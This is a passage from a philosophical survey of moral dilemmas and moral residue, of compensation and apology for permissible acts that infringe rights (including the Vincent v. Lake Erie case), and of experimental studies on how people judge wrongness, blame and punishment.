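Cholbi's view is sensible advice about how to deliberate, but it misidentifies what guilt is about. Agamemnon should feel guilty about Iphigeneia, and it would almost insult her if he felt guilty about the limits of practical reason instead. Cholbi concedes that the regulative ideal was probably the last thing on Sophie's mind. He thinks his view does better when the agent has no personal stake in the choice. But it also implies that this kind of self-reproach grows with the difficulty of the choice, and the moral residue often doesn't. Missing lunch with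 a friend to help an accident victim is an easy decision, but you still have to ring your friend. Someone may agonise for weeks between two charities and owe nothing to the one she turns down.

Sayre-McCord's objection to dilemmas is a moral one. To say that Sophie did wrong whatever she chose is to treat a victim as a wrongdoer. He compares it to a god who arranges things so that his creatures must break one of his commandments, and then condemns them for it. Slightly condensed, his argument runs as follows:

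1. Any moral theory that allows dilemmas demands the impossible.
2. Demanding the impossible is unfair, and any plausible theory will recognise this.
3. Every theory that allows dilemmas has a "fairer counterpart", which replaces the conflicting duties O(A) and O(B) with the single duty O(A or B) and otherwise stays the same.
4. There is no other reason to prefer the original theory to its counterpart.
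5. So any plausible theory that allows dilemmas is worse, by its own standards, than one that doesn't.

Sayre-McCord is most interested in the objection that a theory describing a better morality may not describe more accurately what morality requires. If we work out a fairer tax code, for example, we still owe tax under the old one. He answers that morality is unlike tax law because, if we discovered that other principles were morally better than the ones we had accepted, we would have a reason to think we had been mistaken about what morality requires.

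This is plausible, but premise 4 is weaker than it looks. The counterpart gives Sophie a reasonable duty to save one child or the other. Agamemnon's case is more troubling. If he had both a duty to get the fleet to Troy and a duty to spare his daughter, the counterpart requires him to do only one, so it permits him to kill her. Some people believe in dilemmas because they don't want an opposing duty to make such an act permissible. Sayre-McCord could say that the duty to spare her was weightier, so there was no dilemma, but then the counterpart doesn't help with this case.

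A believer in dilemmas might also try to avoid the charge of unfairness by saying that Sophie did wrong but has a complete excuse. Nobody would then be blaming her for failing to do the impossible. Sayre-McCord says that his argument works only if the wrongs in dilemmas are serious ones that call for blame or guilt, so it doesn't apply to this position. But the position gives up the evidence for dilemmas. If Mason is right to tie blameworthiness to fitting guilt, a blameless Sophie has nothing to feel guilty about, and premise 2 of the argument from residue is false. If her guilt is fitting, she is to blame for something she couldn't avoid, and the charge of unfairness stands.

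### What an outweighed duty leaves behind

Even if there are no genuine dilemmas, a justified choice can still let someone down, as when a friend is left waiting in a restaurant. Ross denied that duties, strictly speaking, can conflict, but he thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance. He thought she also acquires a duty to make it up somehow to the person she let down. Rosalind Hursthouse calls what is left over "remainder", and she complains that philosophers overlook it because they are so intent on asking which act was right.

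Sayre-McCord explains how this can happen without any wrongdoing. You may owe your friend an apology because you disappointed an expectation she was entitled to have, even though you were right to disappoint it. This conclusion is weaker than the one Williams and Marcus wanted. On this view, an outweighed duty can still affect what the agent should feel and do next, which is compatible with there always being a permissible option.

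The idea of moral residue still needs an argument, because some reasons keep no force once they are defeated. If a killer comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding, you may lie to him, and you have nothing to regret afterwards. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, uses this case to show that Williams left out a step. A defeated reason may be cancelled, or it may still be binding. Regret for not acting on it makes sense only if it is still binding, and Williams didn't explain when it is.

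Fives argues that a defeated reason can still be binding. Someone might think that defeated reasons are always cancelled because otherwise an agent could have several binding reasons and be unable to act on all of them. But this is objectionable only if duties agglomerate, meaning that a duty to do each of two things implies a duty to do both, and Williams had already given good grounds for denying that they do.

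This removes an obstacle but doesn't settle which defeated reasons are still binding. Fives's examples suggest that we can test this by asking whether the person owed the duty still has a claim. Your friend does, having not released you from your promise, but the killer has no claim to the truth. A case from Plato's *Republic*, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, falls between the two. You have borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. It would be wrong to return it today, but it is still his, and he can have it back once he recovers.

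Fives counts Ross among those who think that an outweighed duty isn't binding, and takes their view to imply that you should feel no regret about breaking your lunch promise. That doesn't fit what Ross said about compunction, which required only that the promise still had some weight. Fives wants the stronger conclusion that the agent can't avoid doing some wrong, and suggests that people who break an obligation in such a conflict can plead an excuse. This seems mistaken in the lunch case, because a passer-by could rightly help you get the victim to hospital, which is a sign that you were justified and have nothing to excuse.

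### Wronging someone while acting permissibly

The idea that residue depends on somebody's claim is central to Frick's *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*. Frick separates the question of whether the agent acted wrongly, which depends partly on what else she could have done, from the question of whether she wronged anyone. The argument from residue conflates the two. To wrong a person is to injure her in a way that damages your relationship with her, so that she may have grounds for resentment and you have reason to ask for her forgiveness.

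Most philosophers think that you wrong someone only if you act impermissibly. Frick disagrees. On his account, X wrongs Y by doing something if

- Y has a right that X not do it, and
- Y could permissibly and rationally have refused to let X do it.

Frick thinks that the hiker at the cabin acts against the owner's property right and ought to pay for the damage. But she doesn't wrong him, because if she had been able to ask him, he could not permissibly have left her to freeze. Now suppose that a runaway trolley is about to kill so many people that it is permissible to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which is the only way you can stop it. He could still permissibly have refused to die for them. So you wrong him, and Frick thinks it would be "grotesque" to say that you needn't ask his family for forgiveness.

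Frick gives two reasons why the man may refuse what you are permitted to do to him. First, people are allowed to give extra weight to their own interests. Second, he believes morality limits the sacrifices it can require of anyone, however much is at stake. If he is right about the limit, an agent who tortures an innocent person wrongs that person whatever the alternatives were. Frick makes this claim about particular acts, not whole types of act. For example, killing someone who is in months of unbearable agony and can't communicate might not wrong him.

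Frick can therefore reject premise 3. Guilt about having acted wrongly is fitting only if you were at fault, but you feel another kind, "directed" guilt, towards a person you have wronged. Someone who rightly pushes the man off the bridge should feel only the second kind. We can then explain why guilt is fitting without saying that every option was wrong.

The account also explains why some residue is much heavier than the rest. Your friend couldn't reasonably have insisted on lunch while somebody lay bleeding in the road, so on Frick's test you didn't wrong her. Frick discusses a similar case, in which someone misses lunch because his mother has had a heart attack. His apology afterwards is an explanation, and he would think you were joking if you replied "I forgive you". Forgiveness would be a serious matter for the family of the man on the bridge, and they might well refuse it.

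Frick's own example of directed guilt is less convincing. While rushing to finish his paper, he neglected relatives and failed to mourn a friend properly. He feels guilty about this, although he doesn't think his priorities were necessarily unjustifiable. People who say this often suspect they could have managed better, and that suspicion might explain the guilt.

Sophie is a harder case for Frick. Each of her children presumably had a right that she not hand them over, and neither had a duty to agree to die. On his test, she seems to have wronged whichever child she gave up. Sayre-McCord's complaint then returns in a new form, because a victim of the Nazis would need her child's forgiveness. Frick could reply that the Nazi wronged the child far more seriously. A better reply would add that someone forced by a villain to choose doesn't wrong the person he kills, but the two conditions don't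 imply this.

### The politician with dirty hands

Michael Walzer's "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973) describes an imaginary new leader who has won office by promising to end a colonial war. Bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, and his side has captured a rebel who knows, or probably knows, where they are. Although the leader believes that torture is always wrong, he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

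Walzer thinks this may well be the right decision, and that we should want politicians who are willing to make it. He also thinks it is wrong. He says it isn't enough for the leader to feel very bad about what he has done, because he has committed a "moral crime" and is now "a guilty man".

A strict absolutist would say that the leader should have refused. On this view, his guilt is the ordinary guilt of someone who did wrong, and the case is not an example of residue after a justified choice. Most people find this view hard to accept when enough lives are at stake.

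Those who favour the lesser evil hold that whether torture is wrong depends on the alternatives. On this view, torturing the prisoner was permissible because the leader's only alternative was to let the bombs explode, but it would have been wrong if he could have tricked the prisoner into revealing where they were. The leader therefore has nothing to feel guilty about. We might still be glad if he did feel guilty, because a leader who orders torture without guilt may order it next time without looking for another way. But he would then have to go on believing, falsely, that he had done wrong, for the sake of the public good.

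Walzer himself keeps both verdicts, so his view has all the difficulties of genuine dilemmas. It also seems unfair, because citizens who want their leader to give the order and then condemn him for giving it treat him much as Sayre-McCord's god treats his creatures. Walzer has a better reply to this than anyone could make about Sophie, because the leader sought his office and could have known that it might involve such choices.

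Frick changes the case to make it a clearer test. A nuclear bomb will kill 500,000 people in Boston within ten minutes, and the terrorist will reveal where it is only if someone tortures his five-year-old daughter in front of him. If torturing her is permissible, it still does her a terrible wrong, because nobody could require her to agree to it. The agent should feel guilty towards her for the rest of his life. This captures most of what Walzer wanted to say about dirty hands without claiming that the agent ought to have done something wrong.

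The account is less clear about Walzer's original prisoner, who isn't innocent and can stop the torture by talking. He has a duty to say where the bombs are, but it doesn't follow that he has to accept torture if he keeps silent. If he doesn't have to accept it, the leader who tortures him wrongs him too, though less gravely than if the leader tortured a child.

But the prisoner only probably knows, and he may turn out to know nothing. In that case, the order may still have been permissible given the leader's evidence, but it was wrong given the facts, since it hurt a man badly and saved nobody. The prisoner had no information to give and every right to refuse, so on Frick's account the leader has wronged him, even if the leader made the best decision he could on that evidence.

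## Compensation and apology for permissible acts

Frick thinks the hiker ought to pay for the cabin window, although she neither acted wrongly nor wronged the owner. Many philosophers agree that she should pay, but it isn't obvious why. Thomson (1990) says in *The Realm of Rights* that someone who breaks another person's nose should normally pay for the treatment. Unlike the nose-breaker, though, the hiker was right to cause the damage.

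### A right that persists

Joel Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson explain the hiker's debt by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. Suppose you have a right that something not happen. Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), defines the terms like this:

- We *infringe* your right if and only if we make the thing happen.
- We *violate* your right if and only if we make it happen and act wrongly in doing so.

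In Thomson's main example, a child will soon die without a certain drug. The only available supply is yours, in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town and nobody can reach you, so we break open the box and give the child the drug. Thomson thinks we infringe your rights over the box and the drug but do not violate them.

Thomson questions the alternative view that we do violate your rights but have an excuse. The child may be a stranger to us, and we may have broken the box calmly, after weighing everything that mattered, so we can't plead panic or confusion. Besides, a bystander who said we ought not to go ahead would be mistaken.

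It might also be that you never had a right that we leave the box alone in these circumstances. At most, you had a right that nobody break into it when no child needs what is inside. Thomson replies that we will have to pay you some of what the break-in cost you, or at least offer to. If you had no right that we leave your box alone, she asks, why would we have to pay? Applied to the hiker, her argument runs:

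1. The hiker acts permissibly.
2. She owes the owner something for the window.
3. She would owe him nothing for it unless she had infringed a right of his.
4. So she infringed a right of his, which means that he still had it during the storm.
5. So people can infringe a right without acting wrongly.

Thomson thinks we owe you only enough to leave you no worse off than each of us, not the whole cost of the box and the drug, because saving the child is a burden that everyone should share. If four of us break in and the cost is $500, we should give you $400, so that each of the five of us is $100 poorer. She avoids calling this "compensation", because its point is to share a burden.

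This view of the amount is sensible, but it weakens her argument. Suppose you had been at home and opened the box for the child yourself. We would have infringed no right of yours, yet it would still be unfair for you to bear the whole cost, so we should still contribute. If sharing the burden explains the payment, premise 3 is false and the payment doesn't show that your right persisted.

### A right with exceptions

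*Specificationists* think the owner's right never covered emergencies like the hiker's. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, defends this view by starting from four claims that can't all be true:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without his permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without his permission.
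4. But the hiker may use it without his permission.

Thomson accepts that the owner has the right but denies that this makes every unauthorised use impermissible. Shafer-Landau gives up claim 1. He thinks that rights are absolute, so nothing outweighs them, but narrower than they look. On his view, the owner's right has an exception for certain emergencies, so the hiker doesn't infringe it.

Feinberg objected that nobody has listed all the exceptions to even one right. Shafer-Landau answers that we can know most of what a right covers without knowing all of it. Thomson objected that specificationists have to work out when killing is permissible before they can say what the right to life is, so they can't use the right to explain why a killing was permissible. It seems fair for Shafer-Landau to reply that the exceptions may be few and general, and that his opponents have to do the same weighing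 to find out when a right gives way.

The debt is harder for specificationists to explain, because they hold that the hiker infringed no right. Shafer-Landau denies that debts have to come from infringed rights. A driver who fills her tank at a petrol station owes the owner money, though she has infringed none of his rights. Someone can also infringe a right without owing anything. If I run across your lawn to save a child drowning next door, I owe you nothing, even if you have a right that people keep off your grass.

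Neither example is decisive. The driver has in effect agreed to pay for the petrol, but the hiker has made no agreement. I owe you nothing for crossing your lawn because I did no damage. If I had trampled a bed of prize tulips, I would owe you at least an offer to replace them.

Suppose that after the storm the hiker takes the last seat on the last bus home, and a stranger has to pay for a hotel room that costs as much as the window. She has caused two equal losses, but she owes compensation only to the cabin owner. Shafer-Landau could explain this without appealing to rights, by pointing to the bad consequences of letting people use others' property for free. But if the hiker refused to pay, the owner would complain that it was his window, not that a general policy of letting people do this would have bad consequences.

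A specificationist can build this complaint into the right itself by saying that the owner has a right that nobody break his window in an emergency *without paying for it afterwards*. Both sides then agree that he keeps some claim during the storm and disagree only about whether it is a claim against the breaking itself.

The two views are easier to tell apart if the hiker is penniless. If the owner has a right that no one break his window without paying, a hiker who knows she can never pay violates it by saving her own life. Thomson also considers a right of this kind, but she thinks it could be outweighed. Shafer-Landau can't say that, since he thinks nothing outweighs a right. He could narrow the right again, so that it forbids only breaking the window and then not paying once one can afford to. But then whether the hiker violated a right on the night of the storm may depend on what she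 does ten years later. It is simpler to say that she acted permissibly that night and has owed the owner for the window ever since.

Specificationists can more easily explain why the hiker might regret the damage or owe the owner an explanation. Phillip Montague objected that if she infringed no right, there would be nothing to regret or explain. Shafer-Landau answers that the considerations we weigh in deciding what a right covers still matter even when they don't become part of the right, so the owner's interest in his window still counts.

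### The ship and the dock

Philosophers often compare the hiker with the shipowner in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By ten that night, when the crew had finished unloading, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour. The ship signalled for a tug, but none could come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced ropes that broke or wore through, sometimes with larger ones. Wind and waves kept throwing the ship against the dock. The dock owners sued for $1,200, and the jury awarded them $500 (Supreme Court of Minnesota, 1910).

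The shipowner appealed, arguing that it shouldn't have to pay for doing what good seamanship required. O'Brien (1910) wrote the majority opinion in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co*, which upheld the award. He agreed that the crew had acted prudently and that leaving would have been reckless. But they had "deliberately and by their direct efforts" held the ship where she would damage the dock, saving her at the dock's expense. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock, her owner would have owed nothing. O'Brien compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but must pay for it once he can. He added that if the crew had moored the ship with a valuable cable they found on the dock, nobody would deny that they had to pay for it.

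Lewis, one of two dissenting judges, thought the damage was an inevitable accident. He said that on the majority's reasoning the shipowner would have owed nothing if the original ropes had held, and asked why replacing a rope should change that. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, thinks philosophers have neglected this important point. But O'Brien, writing for the majority, never said what Lewis attributed to him. He said only that the shipowner would not have been liable if the ropes had parted and the ship had drifted into something else. A crew that leaves a sound rope tied to save the ship is also choosing to let the dock be damaged.

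Lewis was more persuasive about the contract. He argued that someone who builds a dock and does business with ships accepts the risk that a storm will trap a ship there. The cabin owner never agreed to host hikers, so his claim to payment seems stronger than the dock owners'.

Keating (2005), in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, distinguishes three explanations of why the shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock. The dock owners' right to keep ships away may have been outweighed but still strong enough to require compensation, much as Thomson would say; the shipowner may have committed a legal wrong; or not paying may have enriched the shipowner unjustly at the dock owners' expense. Keating thinks the emergency extinguished the right to keep the ship away, and that the wrong was to save the ship by damaging the dock and then not pay. On his account, most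 of the risk from the storm was originally the ship's, and it would be unfair for the shipowner to shift that risk onto the dock without paying.

An earlier case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, supports Keating's claim that the right was extinguished. A storm forced a family to tie their sloop to a private dock on Lake Champlain. The dock owner's servant untied it, the storm drove it ashore, and the Supreme Court of Vermont held the owner responsible. If the owner may not push the boat away, little seems to be left of his right to exclude it. But Thomson could answer that people may not enforce a right that something else outweighs.

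Unjust enrichment also explains some debts that Thomson's theory doesn't. O'Brien imagined a farmer who takes in a traveller too ill to leave safely and later asks him to pay the reasonable cost of his care. O'Brien suggested that the traveller would have to pay, though he infringed nobody's right by staying. Christie agrees about medicine but doubts that the farmer could charge for a night's shelter. However, unjust enrichment can't explain why Thomson's rescuers should pay for the drug, because the child benefits from it, not the rescuers.

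Christie argues that *Vincent* doesn't support the hiker's debt, because nobody's life was in danger on the *Reynolds*. He thinks people who destroy property to save a life owe nothing, provided they weren't at fault in creating the danger. In *Mouse's Case* (1609), a passenger on a Thames ferry threw another man's goods overboard to keep it from sinking. The court said that the owner of the goods could recover from the ferryman if he had overloaded the boat, but that everyone had to bear his own loss if the storm alone had caused the danger. In the 1950s, the House of Lords likewise refused to make a tanker's owners pay for cleaning up oil that the crew had discharged to save the ship and themselves.

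The American Law Institute's *Restatements*, which summarise American law, take the opposite view, but Christie finds very little support for it in decided cases. One exception is a 1974 Texas case in which a driver swerved onto someone's land to avoid an oncoming vehicle and did $270 of damage. The jury found for the driver, but the trial judge gave judgment for the landowner, and the appeal court said the *Restatement*'s rule would be enough to uphold that judgment.

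These cases don't settle whether compensation is morally owed. The man who lost his goods in *Mouse's Case* was presumably on the ferry, so throwing them overboard helped save him too, whereas the cabin owner was never in danger. The tanker case supports Christie's view better, because the people who had to clean up the oil were safe on land. The trial judge said human lives belong to "a different scale of values" from property. That shows the crew were right to discharge the oil, but not that the people it reached should pay for removing it.

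### Careful people who infringe a right

Many of these arguments rely on a general principle that Spafford calls the *compensation thesis*: if one person infringes another's right and thereby causes them a loss, the infringer alone acquires a duty to compensate them for at least part of it. Spafford thinks the thesis is false, and his main argument concerns people who are unaware that they are infringing a right.

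One of them is the woman who trusted an email that a glitch had sent from someone else's account, and so caused its owner a serious loss. In Spafford's other example, a woman whose car has broken down walks up to a stranger to ask for help. Unknown to her, her identical twin is on a killing spree. The stranger has seen the twin's picture on the news and knocks the woman unconscious before she can speak. According to Spafford, such cases show that the following claims can't all be true:

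1. The careful agent has wronged the victim.
2. The compensation thesis is true, so she alone must compensate the victim.
3. It would be unfair to make the careful agent bear the cost, and no acceptable theory of rights would require it.

Claim 1 is hard to deny. The owner of the account did nothing, so he can't have consented or given up his right. A specificationist might write an exception for misleading emails into the right, but Spafford objects that this would make the act permissible. Zimmerman would call the act permissible anyway, but he could still say that the woman infringed a right, as the hiker did, so the question of who should pay remains.

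Spafford reports that Renée Jorgensen rejects claim 3. She grants that it seems unfair to make a careful person pay, but somebody has to bear the loss, and it would be even less fair to leave it with the victim, since the careful agent at least made a choice that led to it. Some people are also especially likely to be victims of such mistakes, for example because a social convention makes others misread what they say. If victims bore the losses, one person might bear many of them, whereas making the agents pay would spread them out. Jorgensen adds that the victim could fairly be left with the loss if he had consented to the act, but he didn't. Spafford answers that consent may be only one of several things that would make it fair to leave the loss with him.

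Spafford's main reply is that Jorgensen overlooks a third option, sharing the loss. He gets this from luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others except through certain kinds of choice. If a coyote bites a baby, leaving her in pain for life, her neighbours ought to share the loss by making her life better in other ways. They would owe nothing to an adult who was bitten while wrestling a coyote for fun. Spafford thinks the woman who trusted the email is more like the baby, because she couldn't have foreseen the loss. If it was $1,000, she and the victim should bear $500 each, so the compensation thesis is false.

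Sharing losses also answers Jorgensen's worry about repeated losses, at least in part. Suppose nine careful people each cause the same victim a loss of $1,000. If the nine and the victim split the total equally, each bears $900, so the victim pays no more than anyone else. But he has still paid $900 for other people's mistakes about him, and Jorgensen could reasonably say that this is too much.

A bigger problem is that Spafford's cases include only the people he mentions. His formula divides a loss of x among n equally well-off people, so that each bears x/n. In a town of 10,000 equally well-off people, everyone should therefore pay ten cents towards the $1,000, including the woman who trusted the email. This is in effect public insurance, which would be a good way to deal with such accidents. But without such a scheme, the two people still have to decide who pays. Splitting the loss equally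 seems reasonable, though Jorgensen's point that only one of them made a choice might justify asking her to pay more than half.

In many real cases, a third party is at fault and should pay. If a letting agent misdirects a tenant and she breaks someone's window as a result, the agent should pay, rather than the tenant and the window's owner splitting the cost. Similarly, the court in *Mouse's Case* would have made the ferryman pay if he had overloaded the boat.

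Spafford's argument doesn't show that the hiker owes nothing. He says that some philosophers, including Thomson in her later work, exempt blameless people from the duty to compensate without explaining why, and that his argument could supply the explanation. But it depends on the careful agent being unable to foresee the loss. The hiker knows that the window isn't hers and that its owner will be worse off. She isn't to blame either, but she chooses to save herself at his expense, as the crew of the *Reynolds* chose to save their ship.

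The hiker might still be entitled to pay only half the cost. On the version of luck egalitarianism that Spafford starts from, a choice can justify leaving someone worse off only if an alternative would have produced a greater total benefit. The hiker's alternative was to die, so her choice doesn't justify leaving her worse off than the owner.

It is fairer for the hiker to pay the full cost if she can afford it. Loren Lomasky argues that the owner shouldn't have to bear the cost of the hiker's survival when it benefits only the hiker's own projects. Spafford replies that the benefits of an action should be shared equally too, so it is unclear that the person who acts is the one who gains. That may be true of money, but the hiker's survival can't be shared. Thomson's rescuers gain nothing from the drug, so in their case it does seem right for everyone to share the cost.

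### Making good a loss and making amends

A payment after a harm can serve two purposes. It can make good a loss, putting the victim back, as far as possible, where he was before, and it can make amends, which is a way of answering for a wrong. The vandal who pays for a window does both, but the hiker does only the first.

Anyone can make good a loss, but only the wrongdoer can make amends. If a neighbour replaces the pane before the owner gets home, the owner's loss is gone. The hiker may owe the neighbour something, but the vandal still has to make amends to the owner. The amount owed also differs, because the size of a loss depends on what the damage cost, while amends depend on how serious the wrong was. A hiker who did nothing wrong in burning a $3,000 chair to stay alive would owe far more money than a vandal who broke a $40 pane.

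People can also be blameworthy without owing compensation. A man who throws a stone at a window and misses has no damage to pay for. Someone who reads a friend's diary and puts it back in the drawer has cost her no money, but he ought to apologise. Alfred tried to poison his wife but gave her the only cure for her illness, so he even left her better off.

Some payments do little to make good a loss or to make amends for a wrong. Feinberg thought that if an attacker uses a child as a shield and his victim has to kill the child to save herself, she should compensate the parents. Money can't replace the child, and she has done no wrong. A payment might still help the parents with real costs, and it would show that she didn't see their child's death as only the attacker's concern.

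John Gardner tries to explain both kinds of payment in the same way. He argues that when someone fails to do her duty, the reason behind the duty remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A passenger who forgets to pay her bus fare, for example, should post a cheque, because the company still needs money to run its buses. Spafford objects that the company's need gives the other passengers just as much reason to send cheques.

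The objection works against the bus example, but less clearly against the hiker's debt. She had reason to leave the window alone both because it was good for the cabin to have one and because the window belonged to someone else. She is also the one who broke it. Spafford would say this assumes what Gardner needs to prove, namely that infringing a right gives a person a special reason to pay. He may be right, but any argument about rights has to start from some idea like this.

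### What a full apology contains

In a full apology for a wrong, the wrongdoer usually acknowledges what she did, accepts responsibility for it, expresses regret, commits to behaving differently, and offers to repair the damage. Some of these steps make sense even when nobody has done anything wrong.

| Part | Vandal | Hiker | Faultless lorry driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the act | "I broke your window" | "I broke your window" | "I was driving the lorry" |
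| Accepting responsibility | It was wrong and his fault | It was her choice, and she can justify it | He caused the death, but neither chose it nor was at fault |
| Regret | That he did it | That the owner suffered damage | That the child died, and that he killed her |
| Commitment | Not to do it again | To avoid such emergencies where she can | Usually nothing to change |
| Repair | Payment and amends | Payment | Whatever the parents would find helpful, if anything |

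The vandal has to say he shouldn't have broken the window, but the hiker can't honestly say that, because she would break it again in the same storm. A full apology from her would mislead the owner, who might think she had another way to survive or that she regrets saving herself.

The hiker can say, "I am sorry that I had to break your window." She is expressing regret about the damage but also claiming that she had no acceptable alternative. The owner can dispute that claim, for example by pointing out that there was an unlocked shed behind the cabin and she never looked. People often say "I had to" when they mean only that the alternative was inconvenient, so a victim may hear it as an excuse rather than an apology. If the hiker overlooked the shed through carelessness, she owes the owner an ordinary apology for not looking, even though he can see why she was in a hurry.

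Another test is whether the agent can ask for forgiveness. The vandal can ask the owner to forgive him, but the hiker has done nothing for the owner to forgive. On Frick's view, the agent who permissibly pushes a man off a bridge does need forgiveness. He can't truthfully tell the man's family that he would act differently next time, but he can acknowledge that the man had every right to refuse, and ask them to forgive him for overriding that right. His apology would include almost everything in a wrongdoer's apology except the admission that he ought not to have acted as he did.

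Spafford thinks the woman who trusted the email has a duty to apologise even though she doesn't have to pay the full cost. He introduces this duty to answer the objection that, on his view, it makes no difference that the victim had a right. An apology marks the difference between infringing someone's right and merely causing a loss that others have to share.

Jorgensen argues that making people pay for relying on bad conventions teaches them to notice moral reasons they have missed. Spafford replies that an apology would probably teach this at least as well, because an adequate apology, unlike payment, requires a person to understand what she did wrong. He admits that only empirical research could settle this. The reply is plausible when, for instance, a man relies on a convention that women who say "no" mean "yes". But it is hard to see what the woman who received the email should learn,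 since she had no reason to suspect a glitch and would be right to trust a similar email tomorrow.

She can still say that she has acted against the victim's right, that she is sorry about the loss, and that she would never have done it if she had known. Saying this is enough to recognise the victim's right, and it burdens her so little that it avoids most of the unfairness that led Spafford to reject the compensation thesis. But it isn't an apology in the same sense as the vandal's.

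### Owing an explanation or an acknowledgement

Even where a full apology would be out of place, the person who caused a harm may owe the victim an explanation. The cabin owner will return to a broken window and half-empty cupboards. Unless the hiker leaves a note, the owner may think burglars broke in, pay for new locks and sleep badly. She also made a decision about his property that would normally have been his to make. He couldn't take part in it, so he should at least be able to find out why she made it and object if he thinks she was wrong.

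Unlike an explanation, an acknowledgement shows the victim that the person who acted recognises his claim and knows that the cost fell on him. If the hiker pushed $200 under the door without a note, she would pay for the window but acknowledge nothing. If she had no money and left a note with her name and address, she would acknowledge the debt without yet paying it.

People don't owe an acknowledgement to everyone who loses out because of what they do. A baker who opens a better shop doesn't have to write to the baker across the road, who had no right to keep his customers. You owe an acknowledgement to the friend left waiting at the restaurant, but not to the killer at the door. This pattern fits Thomson's theory well, because an acknowledgement seems to be due when someone has a claim that the agent didn't meet. Shafer-Landau could reply that an interest may warrant an acknowledgement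 without being a right. But he would need to explain why the cabin owner's interest in his window warrants one and the other baker's interest in his customers does not.

The lorry driver owes the parents an acknowledgement too, because he killed their child, but that doesn't settle whether he owes them money. Unlike the hiker, he didn't choose to save himself at someone else's expense, so it is better for insurance to cover any losses that money can make up for. He also shouldn't force an acknowledgement on the parents. If they don't want to see him, he can write to them, or let somebody else tell them that he would come if they asked.

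Sometimes you can acknowledge a harm but aren't free to explain why you caused it. Suppose you miss lunch with one friend to stay with another, who has just told you in confidence that she is thinking of killing herself. You can still ring the friend at the restaurant and say that you know she waited an hour, that you are sorry she did, and that you had a good reason you can't share.

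## How people's judgments of wrongness, permissibility and blame come apart

Philosophers have mostly tested the distinction between wrongness and blameworthiness against their own reactions to cases. Psychologists have since asked larger groups about similar cases and found that ordinary people also distinguish wrongness from blame, though not quite as philosophers do, and sometimes distinguish wrongness from impermissibility.

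### Belief, desire and outcome

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, wrote short stories that independently varied whether a character wanted to cause harm, expected to cause it and actually caused it. In one, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal. She either thinks or doesn't think that the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand. The metal then either burns her partner or does no harm because the partner happens to let go. Cushman wrote all eight versions of this story and of seven others, in settings including a carnival and a dentist's office.

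The participants were website visitors, in four groups of 160. Each person read one version from every setting and answered the same question about all of them on a seven-point scale. One group rated how wrong the behaviour was, another how much blame the agent deserved, and a third how much the agent should be punished. The fourth rated the behaviour from "permissible" to "forbidden". Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

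| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In Cushman's study, whether anyone got hurt made almost no difference to how wrong people thought the act was, but it made a substantial difference to blame and punishment. This pattern deserves more weight than the exact percentages. Cushman averaged people's answers before calculating them, so the percentages leave out disagreement between individuals. Outcome might also have explained more if some of the stories had ended with many people being killed.

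Belief mattered more than desire to all four judgments. Cushman finds this intuitive. If I feed a guest a cake that I believe is poisonous, I do wrong even if I have no desire to harm her, but if I only hope that it is poisonous, and don't believe it at all, I don't. By this standard, Alfred did wrong when he gave his wife the cure that he believed was poison. So these people used "wrong" in a sense closer to wrongness judged by the agent's beliefs than to objective wrongness.

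Cushman's participants were slightly more willing to blame people for accidents than to say those people had acted wrongly. This almost reverses one of the philosophers' distinctions, in which someone who judges wrongness by the facts says that the tenant did wrong but is not to blame.

Cushman explains the results with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the state of mind behind it. He thinks judgments of wrongness and permissibility come from the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment draw on both.

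He tested this by changing the harmless endings. In the new versions, Jenny's partner lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned. Judgments of wrongness hardly changed, but blame fell markedly, and whether Jenny caused the burn now explained 56% of the variation in blame. When people look for the cause of a harm and find it elsewhere, they seem to pay less attention to what Jenny was trying to do.

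A further experiment produced the same odd effect. A runner called Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on the salad of his rival, Smith, wrongly believing that Smith is fatally allergic to them. Smith is fine in one version, and in the other he dies from an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad and had nothing to do with Brown. Of the people who read that Smith died, 34.5% gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5% of those who read that he was fine. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%. (The printed story gives the nut allergy to Brown, presumably by mistake, which may have confused some readers.) It is hard to think of a good reason to treat an attempted murderer more leniently because his victim died of something else, so this looks like a side effect of how people think about punishment rather than a principle they hold.

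Carelessness could explain part of the original gap between blame and wrongness. In the story, Jenny doesn't expect the heat to travel down the metal, but readers aren't told whether she should have expected it. When they learn that her partner got hurt, they may conclude that she should have. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, found evidence of such reasoning. When different people judged the lucky and the unlucky agent, the outcome affected all four kinds of judgment, including wrongness, because people thought the unlucky agent was more negligent. When the same people judged both agents, the vast majority considered them equally blameworthy, though the outcome still affected judgments about punishment more than the other judgments.

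The gap between wrongness and punishment is therefore better supported than the gap between wrongness and blame. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* reports that the wrongness–punishment gap appeared again both when the same people made the two judgments and in a mixed design closer to earlier research. In another experiment, some participants were told to share the pain of someone hurt by accident. They punished the person responsible more, but did not judge the act any more wrong.

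### Wrong but permissible

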